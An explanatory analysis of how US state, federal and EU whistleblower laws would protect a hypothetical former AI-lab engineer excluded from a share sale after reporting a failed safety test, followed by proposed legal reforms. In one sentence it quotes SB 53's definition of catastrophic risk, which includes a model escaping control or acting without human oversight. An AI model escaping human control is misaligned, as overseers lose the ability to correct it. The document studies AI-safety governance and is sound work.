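Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples has left her company with 3,000 vested shares. She tells a government agency that the company released a model after it failed a safety test. Two months later, the company arranges a sale at $200 a share and lets other former employees sell up to 1,000 shares each, but excludes her. To win a retaliation claim, she must be someone the law covers and must have made a kind of report it protects. She must also persuade a court that excluding her was retaliation and obtain a remedy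 that compensates her for the money she lost.

Damages are an awkward remedy because she still owns the shares. If the company lists a year later and she sells 1,000 of them at $150, the exclusion has cost her $50,000. If she sells at $250, she is $50,000 better off, and a court might award her nothing, even if she had to sell her house in the meantime. A court order allowing her to take part in the sale would help more than damages, but she would need it before the sale closed.

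| Law | Does it cover her? | Does it cover her report? | Is exclusion retaliation? | Could she recover the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes | Only if she told the SEC about a possible securities violation | Possibly, if it impedes reporting | Not under the rule itself |
| California's SB 53 | Unclear | Only for a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act | Unclear | Possibly, by injunction |
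| California's general law | Unclear | Only for a suspected breach of law | Unclear | Possibly |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | No |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes, if the public danger is serious | Probably | Possibly |
| Illinois law | Unclear | Yes, if the public danger is serious | Probably | Probably |
| EU directive | Yes, if she worked in the EU | Yes, for a breach of the AI Act | Probably | Probably |
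| Proposed federal act | Yes | Yes, if the danger is serious | Probably | Probably |

### SEC Rule 21F-17 and the D. E. Shaw order

Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding an individual's direct communication with the SEC about a possible securities law violation. It protects any "individual", so it covers former employees. It doesn't mention equity, but the SEC has applied it to a company that made earned pay conditional on signing a document.

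According to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023), the New York investment firm D. E. Shaw required about 400 departing employees to sign a release before they received deferred pay and other benefits, which were sometimes worth millions of dollars. In the release, they had to affirm that they had not filed a complaint against the firm with any government agency. Some agreements also required employees who didn't sign, or who later revoked the release, to return deferred pay they had already received and cover the firm's legal fees.

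The condition itself broke the rule because it made reporting harder, and the order does not describe anyone losing money for refusing. The SEC knew of one former employee whom the agreements had at first discouraged from contacting its staff. D. E. Shaw had emailed all its employees in 2017 that they were free to talk to regulators, but it left the release unchanged until 2023. Despite the email, the firm paid a $10 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

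This is the closest legal precedent for OpenAI's old exit terms, but OpenAI's release already allowed the speech that Rule 21F-17 protects, which is giving information to government agencies. The rule does not protect criticising the company to anyone else, which the release forbade.

The rule also applies to private companies. The SEC enforced it against one, Monolith Resources, in 2023, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. But the engineer's report has to concern securities law. A failed safety test might qualify if the company had told investors that it never released a model that failed one. If the company had told them nothing about safety testing, there may be no violation to report.

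Even then, the rule would not restore her money, because D. E. Shaw's penalty went to the US Treasury. A related statute lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting to the SEC, but its main remedies are reinstatement and double back pay, and back pay would be zero for someone who had already left. If her tip leads to penalties above $1 million, she might receive a reward of 10% to 30% of what the government collects. That could exceed her loss, but it would be a reward for the tip rather than compensation for the exclusion.

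### California's AI law

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has forbidden developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition does not mention former employees. If the engineer worked on safety testing and made her report before she resigned, she can argue that she was a covered employee at the time. If she reported after leaving, the company can argue that she was no longer an employee.

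The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects all employees when they report a breach of it, but only covered employees when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, so 60 separate deaths from a chatbot's bad medical advice would not qualify. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

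To be protected, she must also report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The act does not protect her for writing an article or giving an interview.

SB 53 mentions equity only in excluding its "loss of value" from property damage, so a crash in the developer's share price can't by itself make an incident catastrophic under the act. The act does not define retaliation. In other retaliation cases, California courts have usually looked for a serious change in the terms, conditions or privileges of employment. Excluding a former employee from a share sale held months after she left is hard to fit within that test, although she can argue that she earned the shares as pay.

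If she gets past these obstacles, she can ask for an injunction under the act. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. Some tender offers now stay open for only ten business days, so a quick order letting her take part could be worth more than winning a lawsuit three years later.

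Developers must also tell covered employees about these rights. Luskin (2025) praised this requirement in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in any job, and the harm they report need not be catastrophic. But the employee must reasonably believe that the company broke a law or regulation, so the section does not cover reports of a reckless but lawful product launch. It mentions "former employment" only to stop a new employer from punishing someone for a report about an old one, so the engineer's position is uncertain under this law too.

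### New York's deleted protections

New York's original AI safety law, the RAISE Act, protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 removed these protections entirely, even though most of the other changes brought the act closer to California's.

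The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has a section headed "Loss of equity", but that section contains only the same rule about property damage as SB 53. The act gives individuals no right to sue over violations. As amended, it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The engineer would do better under section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which has covered workers in general, "including former employees", since 2022. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is legal. Someone who goes to a public body must usually try to tell the employer first. A court can order compensation for lost "benefits and other remuneration". The section does not mention equity, but shares earned through work fit that phrase better than they fit the term "back pay".

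### Illinois and acts outside employment

Illinois's SB 315 copies most of California's protections, including the narrow definition of a covered employee. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* also repeats the sentence about equity and property damage, and it creates no private right to sue. On its own, the act would give the engineer little protection.

It becomes more useful when combined with the state's older Whistleblower Act. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, in force since January 2025, retaliation includes "any non-employment action that would dissuade a reasonable worker" from reporting. Missing a $200,000 share sale would dissuade many people. The older act protects reports to a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the employee doesn't have to show that 50 people might die. A court can order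 "all relief necessary to make the employee whole".

Her weakest point is again that she is a former employee. The act defines an employee as someone who "is employed", and it mentions former employees mainly to stop a company from interfering with their next job. She would also need a connection to Illinois, where few of the leading developers' staff work. The act's remedies do not expressly include compensatory damages, but a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add them.

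From 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) extends the state's Whistleblower Act to good-faith reports of SB 315 violations. Most of the older protections cover reports to a named recipient, such as an agency or a supervisor, but this addition names none. It may therefore protect an employee who tells a newspaper that her company broke the AI law. A company could argue that SB 315 rules out private lawsuits, but the right to sue comes from the Whistleblower Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin only in 2028, so employees will have fewer violations to report in the first year.

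### The EU directive

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers former workers and, separately, shareholders, and the engineer would be both. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the directive's protection to reports of breaches of the act. The act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so skipping a required assessment could be a breach.

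The directive does not mention equity, but it lists "financial loss" as a form of retaliation. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the company must prove that its action was justified. Member states must ensure that she is fully compensated, and no contract can waive her rights.

It can also protect an employee who goes public, for example in an article, if she has reported the breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public faces imminent danger. None of the US statutes covers public disclosure as clearly.

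The directive works through national laws, which differ in their procedures and in the compensation they provide. Anthropic's staff in Dublin can use Ireland's version. An engineer who worked only in San Francisco might not be able to use any of these laws, even if the company sells its models in Europe.

### Limits on silencing clauses

California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, limits non-disparagement clauses in employment and exit agreements, whether or not the worker has made a report. An employer can't use one to stop a worker from disclosing harassment, discrimination or any other workplace conduct that she reasonably believes is unlawful. The employer must also give anyone who receives an exit agreement at least five business days to consult a lawyer.

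The act does not mention equity, and it protects only speech about conduct that seems unlawful. A carefully drafted clause could still forbid the engineer from calling a lawful product launch reckless. If she ignored an unlawful clause and the company left her out of a sale, the act would help her show that she had broken no valid promise, but it would not give her a right to take part in the sale.

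In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled against a Michigan hospital that had offered 11 employees severance if they agreed not to disparage it or disclose the agreement's terms. The board held that merely offering a severance agreement with such broad restrictions was illegal, because it discouraged workers from using their right to discuss working conditions and act together.

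In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the result in the hospital's case without endorsing the board's broader reasoning, and in February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on applying the ruling. The ruling was still board precedent at the end of 2025, but a board with new Republican members may narrow or overturn it. It excludes supervisors, which could rule out many senior researchers, and it protects speech about working conditions more clearly than speech about a model's danger to the public.

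### The proposed federal act

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover "an employee, including a former employee", and would forbid discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment". That wording is a better fit than SB 53's for a share sale held after someone has left the company. The bill does not mention equity, stock or benefits.

The engineer's report would probably qualify. The bill covers information about a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, so she would not have to show that the company broke a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, while the current and former staff who signed the 2024 open letter feared risks that were not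 yet illegal. But the bill protects only reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company, so it would not have covered Daniel Kokotajlo's public criticism of OpenAI. Sayidali and colleagues put the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

She would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and if she had no decision after 180 days, she could take the case to a jury. Doubled back pay would again be worth nothing to her, but she could claim compensatory damages and "any other appropriate remedy", which might include an order to buy her shares at the sale price. The company couldn't block the claim with a release or an arbitration clause, because under the bill no contract could waive these rights.

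The bill has supporters in both parties. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025), one of its Democratic sponsors, said that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage current and former staff from going to the government. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the House version and that more than 20 public interest groups called on Congress to pass the bill.

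Despite that support, the act has not come to a vote. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the Senate version in committee in July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the act before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

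Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The Senate count is still four short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, and the president could veto any bill that passes.

Broader AI bills could also affect the state protections. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, such a law could remove SB 53's whistleblower section without replacing it. By early December, Transformer counted three leading proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three has been enacted, and Transformer reported that none would override stronger state laws.

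### Naming equity as a form of retaliation

Legislators could remove much of the uncertainty by adding one sentence that defines retaliation to include cancelling or buying back vested equity, and denying a current or former employee access to a sale open to similar holders. The engineer would then not have to persuade a judge that a share sale is a "post-employment" term.

An employer could object that broad phrases such as "in any other manner discriminate" already cover equity, and that a court might read a list as allowing anything it omits. Illinois avoids the second problem by stating that its list is not complete. Deciding who counts as a similar holder is harder. A company might limit a sale to people who left within the past two years, which would exclude the engineer along with 300 others who never complained. If the law made the company justify every such rule in court, it might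 hold fewer sales, which would hurt everyone with illiquid shares. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring equal treatment within each sale and leaving the company free to decide whether to hold one.

### Voiding forfeiture for lawful speech

A second design would void any contract term that lets a company cancel, buy back or block the sale of vested equity because of lawful speech. This would protect an article as well as a report to an agency, and employees could rely on it before a company carried out a threat. Delaware is lenient toward contract terms that impose forfeiture for competing with the company. The statute would stop companies from extending that leniency to forfeiture for criticism, as long as it overrode the contract's choice of law.

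A ban on exchanging silence for money would take a choice away from employees who would happily make that trade. This is a reasonable argument for allowing severance in exchange for silence, but a poor one for letting a company require employees to stay silent to keep equity they have already earned.

Defining "lawful" is a bigger difficulty. If breaking a confidentiality agreement makes speech unlawful, a company can defeat the statute by writing a broader agreement. If it doesn't, the company can't use forfeiture to punish some harmful leaks. Legislators could solve this the way a contract can, by allowing forfeiture only after a court has found serious misconduct such as fraud or trade-secret theft.

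A ban on contract terms also doesn't prevent quiet exclusion, because a company can leave a critic uninvited without a clause about speech.

### Shifting the burden of proof

Quiet exclusion is hard to prove because the company holds the evidence of its motive. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right, and she would have trouble proving hers in court.

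SB 53 already shifts part of the burden of proof to the company. An employee must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action, and the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have excluded the engineer anyway because it suspected her of leaking. She would lose if she had to prove that the company would not have excluded her without the report. Under SB 53, the company would probably lose, because 60% is not clear and convincing. The proposed federal act would adopt a similar rule from a law that protects airline workers.

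Someone who expects to be dismissed, or who has leaked secrets, could file a safety report first to make any penalty harder to defend. The company may then settle a weak claim to avoid a trial, or let a real leaker sell shares. Requiring a reasonable belief in the danger would stop only some of these claims. The rule still seems justified for share sales, because the company writes the eligibility conditions and can record its reasons before it sends invitations to sell. It seems harder to justify for ordinary dismissals, where a manager may have good reasons that nobody wrote down.

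The engineer can't use any of these protections if she doesn't know a sale took place. A statute could require the company to notify every holder of vested equity when a sale opens and to give a written reason to anyone it excludes. The company already has a register of its holders, so the cost would be small, though it might have to disclose its fundraising earlier than it would like.
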